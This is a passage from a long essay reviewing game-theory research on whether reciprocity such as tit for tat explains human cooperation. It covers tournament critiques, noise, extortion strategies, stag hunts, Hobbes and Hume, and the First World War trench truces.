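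In their two-stage version of the first tournament, Rapoport and colleagues divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 per cent of cases. But there it usually met two other nice programs, without Downing to separate its score from theirs, and a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, also nice, won most often. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of these tournaments.

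Rapoport and colleagues also object that most sports count matches won, and by that measure tit for tat came last. This matters to anyone who wants advice on beating a rival, but it does little to weaken step 2. A strategy spreads through the income or offspring it brings, and a player who wins the first round 5 to 0 and then gets 1 point a round for years earns less than it could have by cooperating. Hoffmann similarly points out that knockout contests make sense only if players care how much others get.

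Rapoport and colleagues' argument about payoffs is more damaging. If T is 200, R is 1, P is −1 and S is −200, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a single unprovoked defection would lose tit for tat as many points as it had earned in 200 rounds of cooperation. They suspect that tit for tat would no longer win, and they cite a long series of simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. Sharing a meal and trusting someone with your life are both repeated dilemmas, but a strategy that does well in one could be disastrous in the other.

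### Binmore's criticism

Binmore is the harshest well-known critic of these conclusions. In his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he first complains that admirers credited Axelrod with discovering that cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. Game theorists had known this from the folk theorem for more than 25 years.

Binmore next disputes Axelrod and Hamilton's 1981 claim that tit for tat eventually displaced every other program in the simulated population. When Bruce Linster repeated the simulation, a mixture of programs survived, and tit for tat, the largest group, made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. One would expect a mixture, because once the programs that defect first have gone, the survivors all cooperate with each other and score the same, so selection no longer favors any of them.

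Linster's work also answered John Nachbar's objection that Axelrod's matches had fixed lengths. In a game with a last round, only defection is an equilibrium. The fixed lengths turned out to matter little, since none of the programs exploited the ending. Linster also got similar results with an endless game.

The starting population mattered much more. Axelrod had tried six different mixtures of the 63 programs, and tit for tat ended with the largest share in five. When Linster explored the possible mixtures systematically, tit for tat ended with the largest share in only about a quarter of them. Linster then replaced the 63 programs with all 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can play. Grim trigger, which never forgives, ended with more than half the population from a wide range of starting points, so forgiveness can't be a general condition of success.

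*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied the same small machines in a version of the game where players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. The populations settled into a few distinct states: one of always defect, one of grim trigger, and a cooperative mixture led by a forgiving strategy.

In every such model, the modeler chooses which strategies to include, and that choice can decide the outcome. A common set is always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, of which only tit for tat responds to the other player's moves. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes, as its first principle, that the set should be unbiased and its strategies computationally equivalent.

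The usual list of strategies omits a simple one that Binmore calls tat for tit. It starts by defecting and continues until the opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two players who use it defect once and cooperate ever after. Against tit for tat, it produces a repeating three-round cycle in which each player averages 2 points per round. In a long game, a lone player of either strategy therefore does badly in a population playing the other, so whichever strategy is common keeps the other out. Both populations are cooperative, but only the tit for tat population is nice, meaning that its members never defect first. The payoffs don't determine which of the two a society will get.

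Binmore still credits Axelrod with directing attention to what became the standard approach to choosing among the folk theorem's many equilibria, which is to ask which of them evolution would reach. This assessment seems fair. The tournaments are weak evidence that tit for tat is the best way to behave, but Axelrod used them to ask the right question for step 2.

### Populations that evolve their own strategies

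Axelrod's most famous example is the truces between enemy trenches in the First World War. Binmore points out that the soldiers didn't begin by being nice to each other, so a model full of nice strategies assumes the niceness it should explain. A better test lets strategies arise without people designing them.

Axelrod tried this in 1987 with a *genetic algorithm*, which writes each strategy as a string of digits, copies the successful strings more often, and recombines and randomly alters the copies. When the strategies played only each other, defectors spread first, then ran short of strategies to exploit and gave way to reciprocators. This is close to the sequence that step 2 requires. But Axelrod ran only 40 simulations of 50 generations, and in 11 of them strategies that defected first were thriving at the end. Axelrod expected these strategies to fade, but according to Binmore, Daniel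 Probst later ran far more simulations for far longer and found that trusting reciprocators such as tit for tat succeeded early, while strategies that began by testing the opponent took over in the long run.

Hoffmann cites two studies, one of them Hoffmann's own, in which cooperation evolved from populations of only defectors, with random mutation supplying new strategies. Hoffmann concludes that conditional cooperation evolves under a wide variety of assumptions, that tit for tat is only one of its forms, and that defection can also evolve. On this evidence, the first half of step 2 holds if it means that selection can lead defectors to cooperate, but is too strong if it means that selection reliably does so.

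### Recognising the opponent

*Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Morozov and Feigel, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) presents a model in which each individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent, for example with the opponent's looks or habits. Individuals must recognise opponents consistently over several encounters. High levels of cooperation can evolve in the model without kinship, geography or an explicit rule of repayment.

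The project began when Feigel was evolving small populations of neural networks, which kept becoming cooperative for no reason that Feigel could find. In the Nautilus interview *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov describes the simpler model that the two physicists built to explain this. Its payoffs are 20, 10, 0 and −10. If each individual has a single probability of cooperating with everybody, the population ends up defecting within about 500 generations. If the probability can differ from one opponent to another, groups form whose members may cooperate with each other and with another group while cheating a third.

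A simpler case than their model shows why recognition helps. Suppose a few mutants among defectors carry a visible mark, cooperate with anyone who has it and defect against everyone else. With the standard payoffs, they get 1 from each defector, as the defectors do, and 3 from each other. They never lose the one point that Ann lost by opening with cooperation, so they can spread from a single pair even if everyone meets at random.

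The mark can be forged, and a defector who carries it gets a payoff of 5 from every cooperator who trusts it. Biologists who model cooperation based on such markers have usually assumed that recognition is exact. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) argues that exact recognition is a limiting case, because real recognition often relies on several cues, on learning and on the social setting. Morozov leaves deception, in which individuals hide or blur their features, for later research.

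Cooperation isn't guaranteed in the new model either. A figure released with the paper, in AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, shows two simulated populations over 2,000 generations. One becomes almost completely cooperative and stays that way, while the other collapses into selfishness. Morozov told Nautilus that a type everyone else likes can multiply quickly until its members mostly meet each other, and cooperation then collapses if they don't like each other. Even a friendly dominant group lasts only until a new mutant begins to outcompete it, and after a chaotic period another group takes its place.

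Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist* quotes Morozov as saying that for 75 years the lesson of the prisoner's dilemma has been that cheaters always take over. That is true only of the one-shot game with random partners. In repeated games, tit for tat already treats a cooperator and a defector differently. What is new in the study is that a player's response can depend on who the partner is as well as on what the partner has done. Even these two overlap, since Morozov says that individuals may base their liking for an opponent partly on past dealings, which is something like reciprocity.

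Morozov calls it a stretch to apply such a simple model to human societies. But if early human cooperation did begin this way, it began as favouritism, and people could have started cooperating with the groups they liked while still cheating everyone else.

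## Whether reciprocity lasts under errors, mutation and extortion

Selection can bring reciprocity into a population of defectors, but step 2 also requires it to last. The case for tit for tat has mostly assumed that players make the move they intend and correctly see what the other did, but real people forget, slip up and misread each other. Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit for tat and have long cooperated, until Ann defects by accident in round 2 of this table.

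| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Ann and Ben each keep copying the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round until one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was due to cooperate defects instead, both defect until a further mistake starts the alternation again. The two mistakes are equally likely, so over a long game Ann and Ben alternate in half of the rounds, both cooperate in a quarter and both defect in a quarter. They average ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.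 Rarer mistakes make each phase longer but leave the long-run average at 2.25.

Errors do much less damage in short relationships than in long ones, where tit for tat otherwise has the most to offer. If w is 0.9 and one move in a hundred goes wrong, about five relationships in six end before either player makes a mistake. In a tournament that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered, and tit for tat came sixth out of 21. It also lost its lead in Knight and colleagues' noisy rerun of Axelrod's second tournament.

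### How much to forgive

One remedy is *generous tit for tat*, which always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes after defection. If Ann and Ben each forgive a defection with probability 1/3, a mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before one of them forgives. As mistakes become rarer, their average payoff now approaches 3.

Too much forgiveness invites abuse. Suppose Ann forgives with probability g, and Ben defects once on purpose and then cooperates. He gains 2 points in the first round. In the next, Ann retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs him 3 points. Cheating pays if 2 is more than 3(1 − g), so Ann can safely forgive up to a third of defections. In 1985 Per Molander derived the general limit for long games, which is the smaller of

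1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

The second expression, 1/2 here, guards against a partner who always defects. (The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a limit of 25 per cent for the standard payoffs, but the formula gives a third.) If the game may end before Ann can retaliate, she has to be stricter, and at w = 0.9 the limit falls to about 26 per cent.

Players who know that they have made a mistake can also atone for it. If Ann accepts Ben's retaliation in round 3 and cooperates in round 4, both are cooperating again. This doesn't help when a player misperceives the other's move, since then each thinks the other defected first. Forgiveness of any kind makes sense only while mistakes are fairly uncommon. If nearly half of all moves were mistakes, Ben's behaviour would hardly depend on Ann's, and she would do best to defect.

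### Win-stay, lose-shift

A player can also take account of their own last move. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, a player repeats that move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. If Ann and Ben both use this rule and Ann defects by accident, she gets 5 and defects again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake. A player using this rule also exploits a partner who always cooperates, because after one accidental defection the player gets 5 and keeps defecting.

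Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran simulations in which mistakes were unavoidable and new strategies kept appearing. When strategies could respond only to the opponent's last move, most populations ended up always defecting. If one of the initial strategies was very close to tit for tat, it survived the defectors' early success, drove them out and then gave way to a more generous version of itself. When strategies could also respond to their own last move, 90 per cent of runs had reached steady cooperation after ten million generations, and in about 92 per cent of those the dominant strategy was close to win-stay, lose-shift.

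With the standard payoffs, though, win-stay, lose-shift barely holds off constant defectors. Against a defector it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector alternately gets 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is what two win-stay, lose-shift players get from each other. If the game can end, the defector does slightly better because the 5 comes first. At w = 0.9, the defector's expected total is 31.1, compared with 30 for each of two win-stay, lose-shift players. A player who sometimes keeps defecting after mutual defection is safer, since the defector then gets the 5 less often.

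In general, win-stay, lose-shift resists constant defectors in long games only if 2R is greater than T + P. In the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means bearing a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, this means the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

### Why no strategy is safe for good

In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no strategy without random choices is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game when players are likely enough to meet again. Some mix of mutants can spread against any such strategy. The problem starts with mutants who behave exactly as the natives do in a population of natives, so they score the same and selection can't remove them.

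García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how defectors can invade a population of tit for tat players. People who always cooperate can first become common by chance. At w = 0.9, a constant defector can expect 14 points from a tit for tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, while cooperators and tit for tat players get 30 from one another. Defectors therefore start to spread once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population. If tit for tat is still common, the defectors reduce the number of unconditional cooperators and then die out, but if it has become rare, they take over.

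So luck can undo cooperation, despite Axelrod and Hamilton's ratchet, and it can also undo defection. Among constant defectors, a player who defects first and then copies the other behaves just like everyone else, so such players can become common by chance. Once there are enough of them, a newcomer who cooperates for the first two rounds and then copies the opponent can draw them into cooperation. At w = 0.9, these copiers need to make up only about a tenth of the population. Recovery therefore needs less luck than collapse, at least by these two routes.

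García and van Veelen prove that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game has such a way out. To check that this matters in practice, they simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 that began as constant defectors, with no limit on the complexity of strategies. The average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation took hold and collapsed. More intelligent players would not escape these cycles, because the proof covers strategies of any complexity.

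Other models produce cycles with much simpler strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, allowed only always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate, and their populations cycled through them in that order. In some conditions the populations spent nearly all their time at tit for tat, even though always defect was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than the other two did against it. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found that the level of cooperation could also jump up and down in a way that looked unpredictable.

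### Are cooperative strategies at least the hardest to dislodge?

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak answered the instability results by asking how large an invasion a strategy can survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they showed that no strategy survives every invasion as large as itself. As w approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once can survive any invasion almost as large as themselves. Any strategy that can do this must cooperate with its own kind in all but a finite number of rounds. Constant defection is more fragile. At w = 0.9, tit for tat can overturn constant defection with about 6 per cent of a randomly mixing population.

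This supports Axelrod's view that reciprocity has an advantage over defection, which the folk theorem alone doesn't support. It doesn't guarantee that reciprocity will last, because a series of small invasions can reduce the natives to less than half of the population. The result also doesn't account for mistakes. A population of tit for tat players who sometimes make mistakes can lose to a few players who make them less often.

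Researchers have kept looking for sturdier strategies. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search strategies that remember three rounds. They found a few that cooperate with each other, never let an opponent outscore them in the long run, and resist mutants in populations of any size. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) used machine learning to find a strategy that remembers two rounds and also does well in evolving populations. These results deserve some caution because the winning strategy has often changed with the mix of competitors. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments, and none did well across the different kinds of tournament.

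### Extortion

Reciprocity faces a more deliberate threat from players who cooperate just enough to keep the other side cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that in a very long game Ann can set the relation between her score and Ben's, whatever Ben does. A player's surplus is their points above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The table gives Press and Dyson's strategy for making Ann's average surplus three times Ben's.

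| Last round | Ann's surplus | Ben's surplus | Ann's minus 3 × Ben's | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 if Ann cooperated in the last round and 0 if she defected, plus the number in the fourth column divided by 26. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this rule works. Each round changes Ann's chance of cooperating by 1/26 of the number in the fourth column. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game these changes average zero, and so does the fourth column. This means that Ann's surplus is three times Ben's.

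If Ben always defects, both players average 1 point a round. His average rises as he cooperates more, reaching about 1.91 if he always cooperates, while Ann's reaches about 3.73. A longer memory wouldn't help him. By demanding a larger multiple, Ann can push her own average towards 4⅓, the corner of the kite of possible equilibria, but Ben's then falls towards 1 and he has hardly any reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson compare his position to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusing makes sense for Ben only if he thinks Ann might then ask for less.

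Extortion works badly when it is common. When two extortioners meet, each demands three times the other's surplus, and both demands can be met only if neither gets any. As successful extortioners are copied, they meet each other more often and gain less. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners persisted only in populations of about ten or fewer, where beating a neighbour matters more than scoring well. In larger populations, they mainly helped to displace constant defection, after which win-stay, lose-shift took over.

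Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined generous strategies, the reverse of extortion. A generous player cooperates fully with a full cooperator and, if cooperation falls short, takes the larger share of the loss. Simulated populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. All but very small populations spent more than a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Even win-stay, lose-shift could lose to some rivals. A strategy is robust in this sense if no mutant has a better than random chance of taking over, so generosity can still disappear by luck.

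Extortion does better between two separate groups, because extortioners then never have to deal with each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest buyers and sellers, or rulers and subjects, as examples. In their simulation of hosts and the organisms living inside them, the side that adapted more slowly ended up with over 90 per cent of the surplus, because the other side adjusted to its demands before it could be made to lower them. If this carries over to people, reciprocity could be fair within each social class but extortionate between classes.

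People do resist extortion, even though resisting lowers their own earnings. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with extortionate or generous partners. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous partners did, because people held back their cooperation. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), where the games were long and the players knew that they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. This fits Press and Dyson's reasoning, since players gain little by holding out against a program that will never give way, although the length of the games may also have mattered.

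### How long the good times last

Recent theory suggests that populations can cooperate more of the time than earlier work implied. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 and let new strategies appear often. In one donation game, cooperating cost 95 per cent of the benefit it gave, leaving very little to gain from reciprocity. A population of 1,000 still cooperated nearly all the time if between 0.5 and 5 per cent of its members switched to a random strategy in each generation. When fewer than 0.01 per cent did so, it defected more often than it cooperated.

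Frequent mutation helps reciprocity last by supplying the reciprocators who can break up a population of defectors and, in large populations, by slowing the drift towards unconditional cooperation. It can slow this drift by continually producing defectors, because a tit for tat player scores 9 points against a constant defector at w = 0.9, while an unconditional cooperator scores none. In Nowak's populations of 100, however, more mutation shortened the cooperative periods.

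These results depend on which new strategies appear. Nowak's mutants tend to respond in nearly all-or-nothing ways, and the process works much less well without this bias. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) had already found less cooperation when they replaced the usual assumption that every mutation is equally likely with other reasonable patterns. Nobody knows which pattern best describes how people come up with new ways of treating each other.

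*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) models players who can leave a partner and start again with another, so a cheat can move on. With the standard payoffs, a stable relationship has to open with at least two rounds of mutual defection, a trial period that discourages players from starting again. As the model allows longer plans, the share of starting populations that end in constant defection shrinks towards zero.

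Nowak writes that cooperation is "never fully stable". The models predict that cooperation in a society will repeatedly break down and recover, though it may last for very long periods in between. We can't infer from the models how many years a cycle would take, because a generation could represent a human lifetime or a week in which people copy their neighbours.

In the models, people who haven't met a cheat for a long time lose the habit of retaliating, which does them no harm until somebody cheats. To explain a breakdown of cooperation this way, a historian would need evidence that people had become more lenient beforehand. Without it, a war or famine that changed the payoffs, or made people less likely to meet again, would explain the breakdown just as well.

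## Whether the problem of living together is a prisoner's dilemma

The third step of the account is the claim that sharing food, trading and keeping the peace were repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Several philosophers and economists think that some or all of them were other games. Reciprocity keeps breaking down in the models because Ann can always gain by cheating a partner who cooperates, but in much of what people do together, cheating wouldn't benefit her. If two people are carrying a wardrobe downstairs, for example, neither gains by letting go.

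### Dilemmas, stag hunts and coordination

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better for Ann whatever Ben does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs.

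| Stag hunt | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Ann doesn't want to cheat Ben, but she may worry that he won't turn up. If she thinks he will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to her and hunting hare is worth 3, so she has to be at least three-quarters sure that he will hunt stag before she does the same. Two hunters can therefore both hunt hare even though both would prefer the stag.

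In *pure coordination*, the players' interests coincide completely and they only have to match each other's choices, like two drivers who meet on a narrow road.

| Pure coordination | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

One way to tell the games apart is to let Ben see Ann's move before he makes his own. On the road, he matches her. In the stag hunt, he joins her if she goes after the stag, because 4 is more than 3. She can foresee this, so she goes after it. In the prisoner's dilemma, he defects whatever she has done, so she defects too.

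Talking also helps in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ben hunts hare, he gets 3 whatever Ann does, so he has no reason to lie to her about hunting stag, and she can believe him when he says he is coming. In the prisoner's dilemma, he wants her to cooperate whatever he plans to do, so she can't infer his plans from his promise.

### Hume's farmers and rowers

David Hume described both kinds of problem in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by bringing in the two harvests together. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no reason to help with the second harvest. His neighbour expects this and doesn't help him, so they both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". This is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and the two still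 fail to cooperate even though the second player knows the first player's move.

Hume's other example is two men rowing a boat. They pull together by what he calls a convention, although neither has promised the other anything. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt, because the men get across if both row, but a man who rows alone tires himself out and gets nowhere. Once both are rowing, they also have to keep the same stroke, which is a pure coordination problem. Hume used the rowers to explain property. He thought that people leave each other's possessions alone because each sees an advantage in doing so as long as the others do the same, and that languages and money developed in the same way.

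Hume also explained how the farmers could come to cooperate. He wrote that people learn to do favours for those they have no affection for because they expect a return from someone who will want more favours later, from them or from others. Axelrod made the same argument from repetition more than two hundred years later. A single village can face both games, one when farmers help each other with the harvest and the other when two people row a boat.

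### Which game Hobbes described

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them would fall into a war of all against all. This is the best-known account of the problem that society solves, but readers disagree about which game it describes. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) reviews the main interpretations and finds something wrong with each.

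John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classic example of the prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier compared it to the problem of international disarmament. On this reading, each person does best by attacking, whatever the others do. But Hobbes says that many people "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". These people prefer peace to conquest and attack only because they fear what others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, fear makes no difference, since a player defects even when certain that the other will cooperate.

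Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton treated the state of nature as a repeated dilemma. Peace can then be an equilibrium, so something else has to explain the war. Hampton argues that some people are too short-sighted to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn reply that Hobbes blames reasonable caution, not foolishness, and that under the folk theorem the repeated dilemma predicts neither war nor peace. This is a serious fault in a reading of Hobbes, who wanted to prove that war was inevitable, but less serious in a description of real people, since neighbours with no common ruler have sometimes fought and sometimes not.

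In *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Moehler (2009) argues that the state of nature is a stag hunt, which philosophers also call the assurance game. In Moehler's example, peace is worth 4 to each person, attacking a peaceful neighbour 3, mutual attack 0, and being attacked while peaceful −2. With these payoffs, Ann keeps the peace if she is at least two-thirds sure that Ben will. Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is the main problem, but object that Hobbes also describes people who enjoy conquest for its own sake. People in an assurance game could also reach peace by talking or acting in turn.

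In Hun Chung's 2015 model, Ann does not know whether Ben is modest or a *dominator*, someone who prefers conquest to peace. According to Schaefer and Sohn, everybody in the model attacks if there are enough dominators, or if people value their own lives highly enough.

Moehler's payoffs show roughly how this works. If every modest person would keep the peace, Ann has no reason to attack as long as dominators make up no more than a third of the population. But if she would lose 100 points instead of 2 by being attacked while peaceful, she has to be at least 100/101 sure that Ben will keep the peace, and one dominator in every hundred people is enough to make her attack. Every other modest person reasons the same way, so everyone attacks, although 99 in 100 people would prefer peace.

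Schaefer and Sohn doubt that Hobbes valued life so highly, since he wrote elsewhere that pain can lead people to count death among the goods. They also think that people differ by degree rather than falling into two types. In a simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf, people with varied preferences learned from experience, and even a tiny share of dominators tended to push the rest into attacking. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, which has no dominators, people care how their possessions compare with other people's, and uncertainty about how much others care about this is enough to destroy trust.

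Early humans were in a prisoner's dilemma only if they would have cheated or attacked even a partner they were sure would cooperate. How sure they were of each other is a separate question. Answering either would take evidence about how early humans lived, and none of this provides it.

### The Foole

Hobbes took up the dilemma's central question in the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole asks why anyone should keep a promise when he would gain by breaking it. The relevant case is when the other side has already done its part, as when Hume's farmer has harvested his corn with his neighbour's help.

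Hobbes answers that breaking the promise may turn out well, but only by luck, which nobody can reasonably count on. In a state of war no one survives without allies, and someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join an alliance, or stay in one, only if its members misjudge him.

Moehler gives numbers for a similar calculation, in a society where a sovereign puts cheats to death. Keeping the bargain is worth 4, cheating undetected is worth 6, and getting caught is worth −2. If the chance of getting caught is 3/8, cheating is worth only 3 on average, so the Foole is in an assurance game like everybody else. Any chance above 1/4 would make cheating an honest partner worth less on average than keeping the bargain.

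Hobbes's answer is close to the argument from repetition, except that the cheat loses all possible partners, not just the one he cheated. It therefore depends on the others finding out, and gives someone who is confident of cheating in secret no reason to stop. Moehler cites work by Vanderschraaf that supports the answer on the assumption that everybody knows how everybody else has behaved.

Hobbes's answer is also hard to reconcile with the chapter before it, where he says that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. If performing second is always reasonable, the first party should be able to rely on the other to do it. The two chapters fit together best if the first party can't tell whether the other is a Foole, which favors the readings that stress uncertainty.

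### Society as a set of conventions

The economist Robert Sugden holds that much of social order consists of *conventions*. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each person has reason to follow because the others follow it. Usually some other pattern would have worked as well if people had settled on it first.

Sugden describes a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast where people gathered driftwood after storms. The first person on a stretch of beach could pile up wood above the high-tide line and put two stones on top, and the others then left it alone. If the pile was still there after two more high tides, anyone could take it. Nobody enforced this by law. A latecomer who expects the owner to fight does better to walk on, and an owner who expects latecomers to walk on does better to stand firm. A rule that gave the wood to the last person to arrive could be self-enforcing in the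 same way.

The driftwood game differs from the three in the tables because the two sides want different outcomes and a fight is the worst result for both. In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), Sugden treats reciprocity as a convention too. People return favours in a repeated dilemma because they expect others to do so, and they could have settled into a different pattern.

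Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) treats the main problem of the social contract as how a population gets from hunting hare to hunting stag. With the payoffs above and random meetings, selection leads to stag hunting only if more than three-quarters of the population already hunt stag. Skyrms found that stag hunting was much more likely to take hold if individuals could learn whom to visit. Stag hunters then end up mostly with each other, and stag hunting spreads, provided that people change partners more readily than they change habits. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed much the same solution with their clusters of tit for tat players.

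### What repetition does to the dilemma

Sugden, Binmore and others object that a true prisoner's dilemma would be a hopeless model of society, since cooperation isn't an equilibrium in it and the problem would have no solution. This is right about a single round. But suppose Ann and Ben each choose either tit for tat or always defect for a whole relationship, with w at 0.9. The table gives each player's expected total payoff.

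| | Ben plays tit for tat | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays tit for tat | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Ann always defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a stag hunt, because Ann does better with tit for tat against tit for tat (30 instead of 14) and better with constant defection against constant defection (10 instead of 9). Skyrms says more generally that repetition replaces the problem of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with that of cooperating in a stag hunt. With the standard payoffs, this happens once w is above 1/2, when tit for tat starts to deter constant defection.

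The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one is describing a day's harvest and the other a lifetime of harvests. The repeated dilemma is also a much easier stag hunt than Rousseau's, since reciprocators do better than defectors once they exceed 1/17 of a randomly mixing population, while stag hunters need three-quarters. Step 3 holds if it means that people faced many situations in which trust and distrust could each sustain themselves. It doesn't require every encounter to have been a dilemma.

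Some of the disagreement is real, though. Two rowers on their last trip still both row, because each needs only to be confident that the other will. Hume's farmers need a way to punish each other, so they stop helping if they learn that one of them is moving away next week. Cooperation should therefore survive anonymity and short acquaintance fairly well in a society made up mostly of stag hunts, but not in one made up mostly of repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

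The table also leaves out unconditional cooperators, who can spread by chance among tit for tat players and give defectors someone to exploit. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whether or not the other person hunts stag, so nobody can exploit trusting stag hunters. Cooperation can break down this way only in the repeated dilemma, and anyone who uses this to explain a social collapse has to show that people had something to gain by cheating.

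### The truces between the trenches

Axelrod gave a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* to the quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, where enemy troops often avoided hurting each other between major battles. The evidence comes from the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who studied diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions. Life in these places could be so settled that, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, some soldiers grew vegetables and kept cows for milk, and some trenches had pianos.

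Axelrod's players are battalions of about a thousand men, and each can shoot to kill or shoot to miss. On any given day it is better to shoot to kill, because weakening the enemy helps a battalion survive if the generals later order a big battle there. But if both sides shoot to kill, both lose men for little relative gain. The same units faced each other for long periods, so the dilemma was repeated.

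Many details of the trench truces fit a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if provoked. Battalions rotated out of the front line about every eight days, and the departing soldiers explained the local understandings to their replacements. In Axelrod's account, the truces ended when headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers couldn't fake a raid, because it had to produce prisoners or casualties, and the raids led to retaliation that got out of control.

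The political scientist Joanne Gowa and the statistician Andrew Gelman deny that soldiers gained by shooting. Gowa (1986), in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images*, quotes Ashworth's remark that aggression and survival "were inversely related". Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that holding fire made soldiers safer at once. In his lecture slides, *Mathematical vs. statistical models in social science* (2005), he says that shooting is risky whether or not the other side shoots. If so, holding fire was best whatever the enemy did, and the game was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Gelman wrote on the website Good Authority that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get the men to shoot.

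Ashworth's remark is weaker support than it looks, because the rest of the sentence describes bombs and bullets passing in both directions. It shows that mutual restraint was safer than mutual fire, which Axelrod also believes. The disagreement is about firing on an enemy who is holding back.

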